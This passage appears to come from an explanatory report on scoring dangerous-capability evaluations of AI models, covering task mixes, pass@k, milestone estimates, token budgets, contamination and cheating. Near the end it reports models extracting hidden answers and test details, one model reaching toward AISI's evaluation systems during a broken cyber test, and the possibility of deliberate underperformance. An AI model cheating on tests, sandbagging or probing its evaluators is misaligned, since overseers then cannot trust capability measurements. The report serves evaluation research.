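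The 58 challenges also include none from SOLVE's expert band, which covers scores of 9 and above. Anthropic's most serious cyber threat model concerned AI with expert or superhuman skill at finding and exploiting new weaknesses. A model that fails most hard challenges probably lacks this skill, so the omission mattered little in 2025. If a later model solved all 58, however, the suite could not show how much further that model's ability extended.

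Gekker and colleagues point out that a suite can't include every form of even one type of software weakness. They recommend varying whatever could affect a model's performance, such as the type of weakness, the setting of the attack and the programming language, so that a sudden improvement in one area is less likely to go unnoticed. A rule-out evaluation needs enough tasks of each kind that a model that fails them all probably can't do similar ones.

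Tests of separate skills can still miss the ability to combine them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's newest model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. Real attacks involve dozens of connected steps, so AISI also ran the model on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It couldn't complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial facility. A suite of only the short tasks would not have shown how far the model could get in a longer operation.

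#### Near-duplicates

A skill counts for more in the score when several tasks require it. Suppose a suite has ten tasks, each testing a different skill, and a model has four of those skills, so it scores 40%. If the designer adds five variations of a task the model can do, the score rises to 9 out of 15, or 60%. If the five variations are of a task it can't do, the score falls to 4 out of 15, or 27%.

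Gekker and colleagues nevertheless recommend some overlap between tasks, because a capable model may fail a single task for an incidental reason and a weak one may pass it by luck. An evaluator can keep this overlap without giving it extra weight by averaging the results within each family of similar tasks and then averaging across families. In the example, the score stays at 40% whichever variations the designer adds.

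In 2024, METR suggested a compromise, weighting each family by the logarithm of its number of tasks. A family of 16 tasks would then count twice as much as a family of 4, rather than four times as much. Taken literally, the rule gives a single-task family no weight, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, so an evaluator would have to adjust it for small families.

#### Tasks that are hard to run

Some tasks never contribute to the score because the evaluator can't get them to work. Anthropic ran 39 of Cybench's 40 challenges and left out the last because of infrastructure and time constraints. Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of the 39, or 56%. The missing challenge could hardly change that rate, which would be 55% if the model failed it and 57.5% if the model solved it. But if a developer left out ten of 40 tasks and the model solved 15 of the other 30, the reported rate would be 50%, while the rate on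 the full suite could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

Leaving out many tasks is especially worrying when the missing tasks have something in common. Tasks that need many machines, specialised equipment or long running times are probably the most likely to break, and they may also be among the most realistic. Technical problems can also lead evaluators to simplify the tasks they keep. In Zero Energy, AISI had to switch off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well with the software that simulated the network. The range had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. It also had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This doesn't show that the newer models could defeat a network with the security feature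 switched on and defenders responding.

### Choosing tasks that current models fail

Designers have good reason to prefer tasks that current models fail, since a suite of tasks that every model completes can't show differences between them. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI said environments without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it set out to build harder ones.

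Scores on hard tasks can also rise quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a private suite with a fixed set of tasks at each difficulty level. The leading models at each point scored near zero on the hard tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular averaged across different models and changed the surrounding software over time, so the increase doesn't measure the progress of any one model. The increase still shows why a developer cannot rely on a low score on hard tasks as a safety margin for long.

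Selecting tasks *because* a particular model failed them causes other problems. Success varies from one attempt to the next, so some of the failures are bad luck. Imagine 100 tasks, on each of which a model has a 30% chance of success. The designer runs the model once on each task and keeps the roughly 70 that it fails. On those tasks the model has so far scored 0%. If the designer runs it again, it will complete about 21 of them, or 30%, and will seem to have improved a great deal without changing at all. The designer can avoid this by discarding the results used for selection and testing the model afresh.

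A fresh test doesn't remove every bias. The selected tasks over-represent the weaknesses of the model used to select them, so a different model of equal ability will tend to score higher. Selecting the tasks that a model failed also keeps faulty tasks that nobody could complete. If 5 tasks in 100 are faulty and the model solves 80 of the other 95, 20 tasks remain, and a quarter of them are impossible. To reach 50% on the new suite, a model has to complete 10 of the 15 sound tasks, or two thirds. This makes the threshold harder to reach, which is dangerous in a rule-out evaluation because a capable model could fall below it.

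Anthropic's 42 programming problems avoided this bias because the company chose them by how long a person would need to solve them, not by whether Claude had failed them. A designer who wants more difficult tasks can also avoid it by first deciding what level of difficulty and which skills the threat requires. The designer can then use current models' results to check whether the suite leaves room for higher scores.

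### Reporting the rate for each band

Publishing the completion rate for each difficulty band lets readers see whether the total reflects broad ability or many easy tasks. Readers who disagree with the designer's weights can also apply their own.

AISI reported its results this way in July 2026, when it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with leading closed ones. It used 70 of the 96 tasks in its cyber suite to keep the results comparable with earlier ones. Of these, 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 were at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task, and AISI averaged the success rates. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four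 months earlier.

The two easier levels contain 43 of the 70 tasks. A model that completed only those 43 would score 61%, while one that completed only the 27 practitioner and expert tasks would score 39%. So the average alone couldn't show that the open model had caught up on difficult work. AISI found that the models performed similarly at all four levels, which makes the comparison much more convincing.

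Reporting by band also shows progress that a total would hide. No model could complete AISI's expert tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. If expert tasks were weighted as in the 70-task suite, that increase would add only about 8 points to the total, while a similar increase on apprentice tasks would add 26. AISI plotted the results for Claude Mythos Preview by level, so the change was easy to see. However, it gave models up to 50 million *tokens* (the small units of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt at the two harder levels, compared with 2.5 million at the two easier ones. Anyone combining the levels has to account for that difference.

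The disadvantage is that each band contains few tasks. One more success on a hard challenge would have raised Claude Opus 4's rate in that band by 7 percentage points but its overall rate by less than 2. There are only eight expert tasks, so each one changes that band's rate by 12.5 points. A developer that sets a separate threshold for each band will therefore get more results that depend on one or two tasks.

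A threshold for a single difficulty band can still be more useful for a safety policy. If the worrying ability corresponds to hard tasks, results on the medium band provide early warning, and results on the easy band mainly confirm that the test is working. Gekker and colleagues recommend including tasks at the dangerous level and somewhat below it so that the evaluator can see when a model is approaching that level. If the threshold had been 50% of medium challenges, Claude Opus 4 would have been clearly below it at 33%, and adding easy challenges could not have changed that.

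In 2024, METR tried to produce a single number that wasn't determined by the mix of tasks. It wanted a measure that was continuous and "evenly-spaced", meaning that each step up the scale should represent a similar increase in dangerous capability. A developer could then express a safety buffer as a distance on the scale and forecast when a model might cross a threshold. METR noted that the share of tasks completed would be such a measure if the tasks were spread evenly across levels of dangerous capability. Since it couldn't assume that they were, it grouped them into seven levels by human completion time. The lowest level covered tasks of one to four minutes and the highest covered tasks of 64 to 256 hours, with each level's tasks four times as long as those in the level below.

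METR averaged a model's success rates within each level and added up the seven averages, giving a score between 0 and 7. Adding fifty more five-minute tasks would make the average for their level more precise but would not give that level more weight. METR could therefore expand the suite without rewriting its thresholds. It could also convert the score into a task length, an early form of the time horizon. The equal-weight figure of 45% for Claude Opus 4 applies the same principle to three bands, although they are not evenly spaced.

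METR's own examples show that such a score can still mislead. In one, a model completes almost all tasks that take a few minutes, half of those that take a few hours and almost none that take longer, for a score of about 3.3. In another, the success rate declines slowly from 100% on the shortest tasks to 20% on month-long ones, for a score of 3.7. The second model scores higher even though it fails 30% of the tasks that take a person only several minutes. METR advised evaluators who see this pattern to assume that the score misrepresents the model's abilities. METR also had not yet tested whether its levels were evenly spaced in practice, and it had only one or two tasks in each of the top two levels.

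## Scoring attempts and partial progress

An AI model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators usually give it several. They then need a rule for turning a mixed record, such as two successes and eight failures, into a result for that task. Four rules are common. If p is the per-task success rate, they give very different results even with only five attempts:

| Rule | Expected result for one task | With p = 30% and five attempts |
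|---|---|---|
| Mean success | p | 30% |
| At least one success in k attempts (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 83% |
| Success in all k attempts | p^k | 0.2% |
| A minimum share of successes, here two in five | chance of reaching that share | 47% |

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p per attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a whole suite, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to each task and then averages the results. Averaging the success rates first would give the wrong answer. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts on each of two tasks has a pass@5 of 83%. If it succeeds 60% of the time on one task and never on the other, its mean success rate is still 30%, but its pass@5 is only 49%.

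Two scoring rules can rank the same models in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues discuss models that do better on a single attempt, but worse when given many, after training that rewards correct answers. They explain that the training can make success nearly certain on some problems but less likely on others. Suppose a model starts with a 20% success rate on each of ten tasks, and after training it succeeds 90% of the time on four of them and never on the other six. Its mean success rate rises from 20% to 36%, but its pass@30 falls from almost 100% to 40%.

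An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average. The unbiased estimator, which *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) credits to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success. With two successes in ten attempts, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain no success. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 196/252, or 78%, compared with 67% from the simpler method. The matching estimator for success in all k attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

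The formula for pass@k also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose the setup of each test session determines the outcome, so that a model succeeds on every attempt in one session out of ten and fails on every attempt in the other nine. Its overall success rate is 10%, which would give a pass@10 of 65% if attempts were independent. But ten attempts within a single session include a success only 10% of the time.

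### Whether an ability exists and whether it is reliable

Pass@k measures whether a model can do a task at all, given enough attempts. Success in all k attempts shows whether someone could depend on the model to do it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats the two as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on a model's ability. Mean success lies between them and estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Requiring a minimum share of successful attempts sets a level of reliability but ignores any reliability beyond that level.

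The relevant measure depends on the threat. Pass@k suits an attacker who can practise on a private copy of a program and needs only one success, but an attacker whose first mistake would alert the victim needs a high success rate on a single attempt. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its 2025 cyber tests. It reasoned that even a moderate success rate could be a real help in attacking web applications, because an attacker can test the attacks locally and failure has few consequences. For attacks across several machines, it wrote that succeeding once in many attempts may not directly help novices, who need the model to do everything unaided, though experts could still benefit.

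An evaluator also has to decide what counts as an attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* describes a test of office software agents, with 507 tasks and 20 attempts at each, that counts crashes and connection errors as failures. If 5 of a model's 20 attempts crash and 4 of the other 15 succeed, its success rate is 20% under this rule and 27% if the evaluator discards the crashes. Counting crashes as failures makes sense for a company that wants to know whether a product works, but in a rule-out evaluation it lowers the score for reasons that may have nothing to do with the model's ability.

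### How easily the one-in-ten rule triggers

Anthropic's 2023 rule for autonomy applied pass@10 to each of five tasks and required at least three passes. If a model has probability q of passing each task, the probability that it passes at least three is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, q is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the three terms add up to 77%. The following results are for other success rates, assumed to be the same on all five tasks.

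| Success rate per attempt | Chance of passing a given task | Chance of passing at least 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 1% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that succeeds on about 6.7% of attempts has an even chance of triggering the rule, which makes the rule far more sensitive than "50% of the tasks" suggests. If Anthropic had required half of all attempts to succeed, a model with a 10% success rate would almost never have reached the threshold.

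Anthropic meant the rule to catch models that succeed 10% of the time. With so few tasks, however, it misses a model with exactly that success rate in 23% of tests, and a model that succeeds only 5% of the time triggers it in about a third of tests.

The rule also favours models that can pass more of the tasks. A model that succeeds half the time on two tasks and never on the other three has a mean success rate of 20%, twice that of the model in the example, but it can never trigger the rule because it can't pass a third task.

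### Several rules in one system card

By 2025 Anthropic was using different rules for different tests, and its system card for Claude Opus 4 contains at least four.

| Test | Scoring rule | Claude Opus 4 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 programming problems | Mean over 10 runs | 39.5% | 50% |
| Data deduplication | Share of trials that succeed | 32.6% | 20% |
| Speeding up language-model training | Average of the best speedups | 2.99 times | 4 times |
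| Training a simulated four-legged robot to move | Best run | 1.25 | 1 |
| 58 cyber challenges | At least one success in 30 attempts | 53% | none |

Claude Opus 4 would have passed two of the AI research tasks if judged by its best runs, but not if judged by its typical runs. When it tried to speed up the training of a small language model, its best run exceeded the target of a fourfold speedup, but its average did not. On the robot task, one run scored above the threshold, but the model generally scored well below it. The best score tends to rise with the number of runs, so readers can't compare two best scores without knowing how many runs produced each.

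Anthropic also took the best score across versions of a model, and gave its decision-makers the scores of every version it had tested during training. One early version of Claude Sonnet 4 scored at the threshold on the robot task, while the released version's best score was 0.35.

The cyber rule is the most generous, because a challenge that a model solves in only 2.3% of its attempts has an even chance of counting as solved after 30 tries. The 53% on cyber challenges and the 39.5% on programming problems therefore measure different things, even though both look like a share of tasks completed.

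#### The data-deduplication test

The data-deduplication test, Anthropic's file-cleaning task, uses two cutoffs, one for each trial and one for the model. Each program receives an *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flagged lines that are duplicates) with recall (the share of duplicates the program finds). With precision P and recall R, the score is 2PR / (P + R), so a program with 90% precision and 72% recall scores 80%. A trial succeeds if the F1 score is at least 80%, and the model crosses the threshold if 20% of its trials succeed.

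Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 trials, or 27.6%, so it crossed the threshold, as Claude Opus 4 had. The median F1 score was 74.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 76.2% for Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic had required the median trial to reach 80%, both models would have failed. If it had lowered the cutoff for success to 75%, at least half of Claude Opus 4's trials would have counted as successes.

Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, but its score would be very different under the other rules. Its estimated chance of at least one success is 88% in five attempts and 99% in ten, while its estimated chance of five successes in a row is 0.2%.

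### Credit for part of a task

Pass-or-fail scoring gives a model no credit for completing most of a long task. It is also impractical for measuring rare successes, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 runs, on average, to produce one success. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate such small probabilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They start with *end-to-end* runs of the whole task and use the share that succeed as the estimate. If none succeed, they use partial progress instead.

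Their milestone method divides a task into steps that an agent (a model together with its scaffold) must complete in a fixed order. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that step. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

P(task) = P(M_1) × P(M_2 | M_1) × … × P(M_n | M_(n−1))

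Here P(M_2 | M_1) is the chance of reaching the second milestone after reaching the first.

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* gives the example of a task with two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so the agent completes the whole task once in 400 attempts on average. A tester who makes 100 full runs will most likely see no successes, and only about five runs will reach the second milestone. For roughly the same cost, the tester could instead make 100 attempts at each milestone. This reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of 9.5, which means the estimate changes less by chance from one test to another.

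Ability on a long task can also seem to appear suddenly, because the success rates on its steps multiply. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model with a 30% chance of completing each of five steps has a 0.2% chance of completing all five. It would probably fail 128 full attempts in a row. If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, its chance of completing the task rises to 17%.

#### How well the estimates matched

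*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone method on ten programming, logic and mathematics tasks where success was common enough to measure directly. The researchers chose these tasks because each step depended on the one before. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and sampled each milestone 100 times, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

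The milestone method's estimates were good when the researchers counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the planned order. The observed success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the observed rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

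The agents had found other ways to finish. In one problem, for example, the model calculated in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. Agents can also skip a step, guess its answer or complete it without showing the grader. One DeepMind task put installing a piece of software after signing up for an online service, although an agent could have done them in either order. Scoring by steps suits tasks such as setting up a digital wallet, where an agent can hardly change the order of downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address.

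The starting point for each milestone also affects the estimate. In the one task where the estimate was wrong even under strict grading, only 7 of 100 attempts reached the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Starting the second milestone from those solutions made the estimate too low. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised it to 4.3%, well above the observed rate of 1%.

If an agent makes no progress on a milestone, Phuong and colleagues have an expert help it. In the *expert best-of-N* method, the model proposes N possible next actions, and the testers rank them by how likely the model was to produce them. The expert chooses the highest-ranked action that seems to make progress. Choosing the action ranked i multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1 / (i(i + 1)). If the expert picks the top-ranked action twice and the third-ranked action once, the estimate is 1/2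 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 48.

This method performed worse than milestones. Højmark and colleagues found that its estimates had little relation to the observed success rates and were always too low. Each step at least halves the estimate, even if the expert takes the first choice, so a task with ten trivial steps gets at most 1 in 1,024, however reliably the model completes them. The method can still uncover rare behaviour on tasks that don't divide into milestones, but it takes a lot of expert time, and another expert might choose differently.

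In a rule-out evaluation, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a longer account of the same experiments, advises against using any of these methods except end-to-end runs for critical decisions. That leaves evaluators without a good way to estimate very low success rates, for which end-to-end runs are least practical.

#### Many attempts at a chain of milestones

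A low chance of success in one run can also mislead if an attacker can keep trying. On one DeepMind task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed all ten of their unaided attempts at every milestone. The DeepMind researchers reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one run. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what could be concluded from the same forty failures about a longer series of attempts.

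At 97.5% confidence, forty failures are still compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, the risk depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has less than a 0.6% chance of finishing within 100 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 98%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found that the record supports a risk under 1% for up to 185 attempts in the first case, but only 10 in the second.

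Even these figures depend on the assumptions that there is no other route to the goal, that the agent doesn't improve during the task, and that the prepared starting points are no harder than those it would reach by itself. The forty failures can't be used to test these assumptions.

### The 32-step network attack

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network shows that partial progress and complete success can differ widely. AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that complete all 32. The right-hand column of the table below gives the share of runs that would finish if a model were equally likely to get past each step.

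| Model | Average steps | Runs completed | Completions expected with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that AISI later tested with its American counterpart at NIST, the US standards agency. It completed 53% of the steps on average, so it would cross a 50% threshold based on steps. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it finished only 10% of its runs, which would put it far below a 50% threshold based on completions.

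An average of 16 steps on a 32-step attack could come from a model that always stops halfway, or from one that finishes half of its runs and gets nowhere in the others. Only the second model could carry out the attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over ten runs. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average across all its runs.

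All three models finished fewer runs than would be expected if every step were equally difficult. Ten runs are too few to show why, but the steps do differ in difficulty. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An extra step near the end is therefore probably a bigger advance than one near the beginning, though both add the same amount to the average. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a third measure, which groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by those.

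Both measures have risen quickly. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. By the time of the Kimi K3 tests, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, or 89% of the total, and The Decoder reported that the strongest finished six or seven runs in ten. The simulation also gives models an advantage they might not have on a real network, because it has no active defenders and, according to AISI, no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model can make mistakes that set off alerts without lowering its score.

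Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted route to success. An evaluator therefore has no fixed list of steps to count, and AISI's headline result was the number of complete successes. The two GPT-6 models' perfect score covers only completed runs, so it presumably excludes any that ended early.

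## Running the tests so that passes and failures mean something

Scoring rules take every recorded pass and failure at face value. But a model can fail a task that it could have completed under better conditions (a *false failure*), or pass one without using the skill that the task was meant to test (a *false pass*). Suppose a model deserves to pass a share T of the tasks. If errors in testing turn a share a of those passes into failures, and a share b of the deserved failures into passes, the measured rate is

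R = T × (1 − a) + (1 − T) × b

With T at 55%, a at 15% and b at 5%, the model scores 49% and lands just under a 50% threshold.

### False failures

Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 on Anthropic's second suite of AI research tasks, compared with 0.440 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Prompts and settings may partly explain the lower score, since staff had tuned the suite mainly for the older model. Yet Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 did far better on some similar work. In a test of optimizing low-level code, it achieved a speedup of about 74 times, compared with about 16 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7. If Claude Opus 4 was at least as good at research as its predecessor, its score on the second suite was too low by at least 0.085.

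Anthropic was still investigating the cause of the reversal when it published the scores. According to The Decoder, newer models scored lower than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks in AISI's tests. A reversal is therefore a reason to check the elicitation, but not proof that it was poor.

An error of 0.085 made no difference to the verdict on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the model scored 0.245 below the threshold of 0.6. Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 0.6124 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same suite, up from 0.604 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the prompts had suited those two models as badly as they may have suited Claude Opus 4, both would have scored well below the threshold instead of just above it.

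Changing the scaffold had an even larger effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested the model on kernel optimisation, which means speeding up the low-level routines that do an AI system's heaviest calculations. The model's best run made the code 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. By that estimate, the experimental scaffold raised the model's best result from just under 8 hours of expert work to more than 40.

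Both results were over Anthropic's 100-fold threshold for this task, so the scaffold didn't change the outcome of the test, only how far over the threshold the model appeared to be. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that the available tools were keeping the model from using some of its ability. The comparison is rough, since both figures are best results.

Anthropic found a smaller effect when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model performs by typing commands. The model scored 57.5% with a general-purpose scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Some changes hardly matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a longer prompt that urged Claude Opus 4.6 to use its tools more and write its own tests raised its score only from 80.8% to 81.4%. An evaluator can't know in advance which changes will matter, so a claim that a model was well elicited depends on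 how many alternatives the evaluator tried.

#### Budgets that run out

A model can also fail because it runs out of computing budget. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI recorded the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each one. Tasks that take people longer generally needed more tokens, although the relationship varied a lot. A model with a fixed budget therefore tends to run out on the longest tasks, which are usually the ones that matter most for a dangerous capability.

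*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The researchers gave the models larger token budgets, let them submit more than one answer, and condensed their earlier work so they could continue for longer. They argue that many published scores come from a single restrictive budget, so a low score may reflect the test's settings rather than the model's ability.

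On two cyber ranges, the 32-step network attack and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. When AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens, the model was still improving when it reached the limit. Its score measured what it could do with that budget, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

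The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving, because newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. The Decoder reports that the length of task the models AISI tested could complete doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days with a lower budget.

An evaluator has to limit how many tokens each attempt can use, and AISI suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds in 2% of attempts that use 2 million tokens each, 25% of attempts that use 10 million and 40% of attempts that use 50 million. It then uses 100 million, 40 million and 125 million tokens per success. The figure is high when the budget is too small because the model almost never succeeds, and high when the budget is too large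 because most of the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed.

AISI recommends the budget with the lowest cost per success, here 10 million tokens, to bring out a model's ability without overspending. That suits evaluations of the threat from cost-conscious attackers. A well-funded attacker might pay three times as much per success to raise the success rate from 25% to 40%, so an evaluation meant to rule out that threat needs the larger budget. A simple check is to run a sample of tasks at two budgets. If the completion rate still rises at the larger budget, the smaller budget caused some of the failures.

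#### Refusals and broken environments

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many dangerous-capability tests consist of such requests. If a model would succeed in 60% of attempts but refuses a quarter of them, it scores 45%. Someone who gets around the refusals, or steals the model and trains it not to refuse, would have a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

Anthropic therefore also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, from which it has removed the safety training. METR (2026) likewise received a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol along with the final one. In its cyber tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic watched for refusals and didn't find that they had lowered the scores.

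A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises a test and has reason to hide what it can do.

Other false failures come from the software that runs the test. When Anthropic compared results across its autonomy tests of Claude Opus 4.6, it found problems with grading, validation and the format of submissions. In some runs, the model kept working on a solution that was already good enough and introduced a bug before submitting it. Anthropic thought these problems had little effect on its conclusions because it ran each test 30 times and mostly reported the best score. That reasoning doesn't apply to tests scored by an average, such as the hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, because every false failure lowers the average.

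A model may also fail before it reaches the part of a task that the evaluator cares about. Claude Mythos Preview didn't complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial facility. It got stuck in sections involving ordinary IT systems, and AISI warned that the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. Starting some runs after the IT sections would test that skill directly.

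### False passes

A model that has seen a task's solution during training may reproduce it from memory. Evaluators call this *contamination*. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the tasks and can solve 40% of the rest, it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40, or 52%. This puts it above a 50% threshold that it would have missed by 10 points without the memorised answers.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents contamination in models from three developers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the description and the fix when given only a problem's identification code.

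This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. Better evidence that memory affected the results is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly when the software's developers had introduced that parameter.

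A model that hasn't memorized a solution may still be able to find it during the test. For this reason, the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, from its AI model rankings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the answers from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

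Lenient grading also produces false passes, even when the model takes no shortcut. In SWE-bench Pro, some tests check only part of the feature the model has to build, so an incomplete solution can pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while reviewers working with AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

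#### Cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

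METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
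| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

How the evaluator counts cheating can change a simple completion rate in the same way. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 20 tasks, solving 6 honestly, cheating on 6 and failing 8. It scores 30% if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 43% (6 of 14) if the evaluator discards them, and 60% if the evaluator counts them as successes. The model would therefore cross a 50% threshold only if cheating counted as success.

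A model may cheat on a task because it can't do it or because cheating is quicker, so none of the three ways of handling attempts that involve cheating shows what the model could have done honestly. Counting them all as failures can hide ability, while counting them all as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves less evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

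When Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it found 11 problems that a multi-agent version of the system had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the system still solved 8 of them. Rerunning was better than marking all 11 as failures, which would have been wrong in most cases. But rerunning a long software task costs much more, and closing one loophole doesn't guarantee that the model won't find another.

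Whether a shortcut shows a dangerous ability also depends on the threat being tested. Extracting a hidden answer is no evidence of programming skill, but it may show that a model can find weaknesses in computer systems. An evaluator testing for cyber threats could therefore lose a relevant result by discarding the attempt.

METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The completion data alone could not have supported that conclusion. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a high cheating rate is partly a result of how the test is written.

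A broken test can also prompt cheating. AISI once misconfigured a cyber evaluation, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Tasks that nobody can pass

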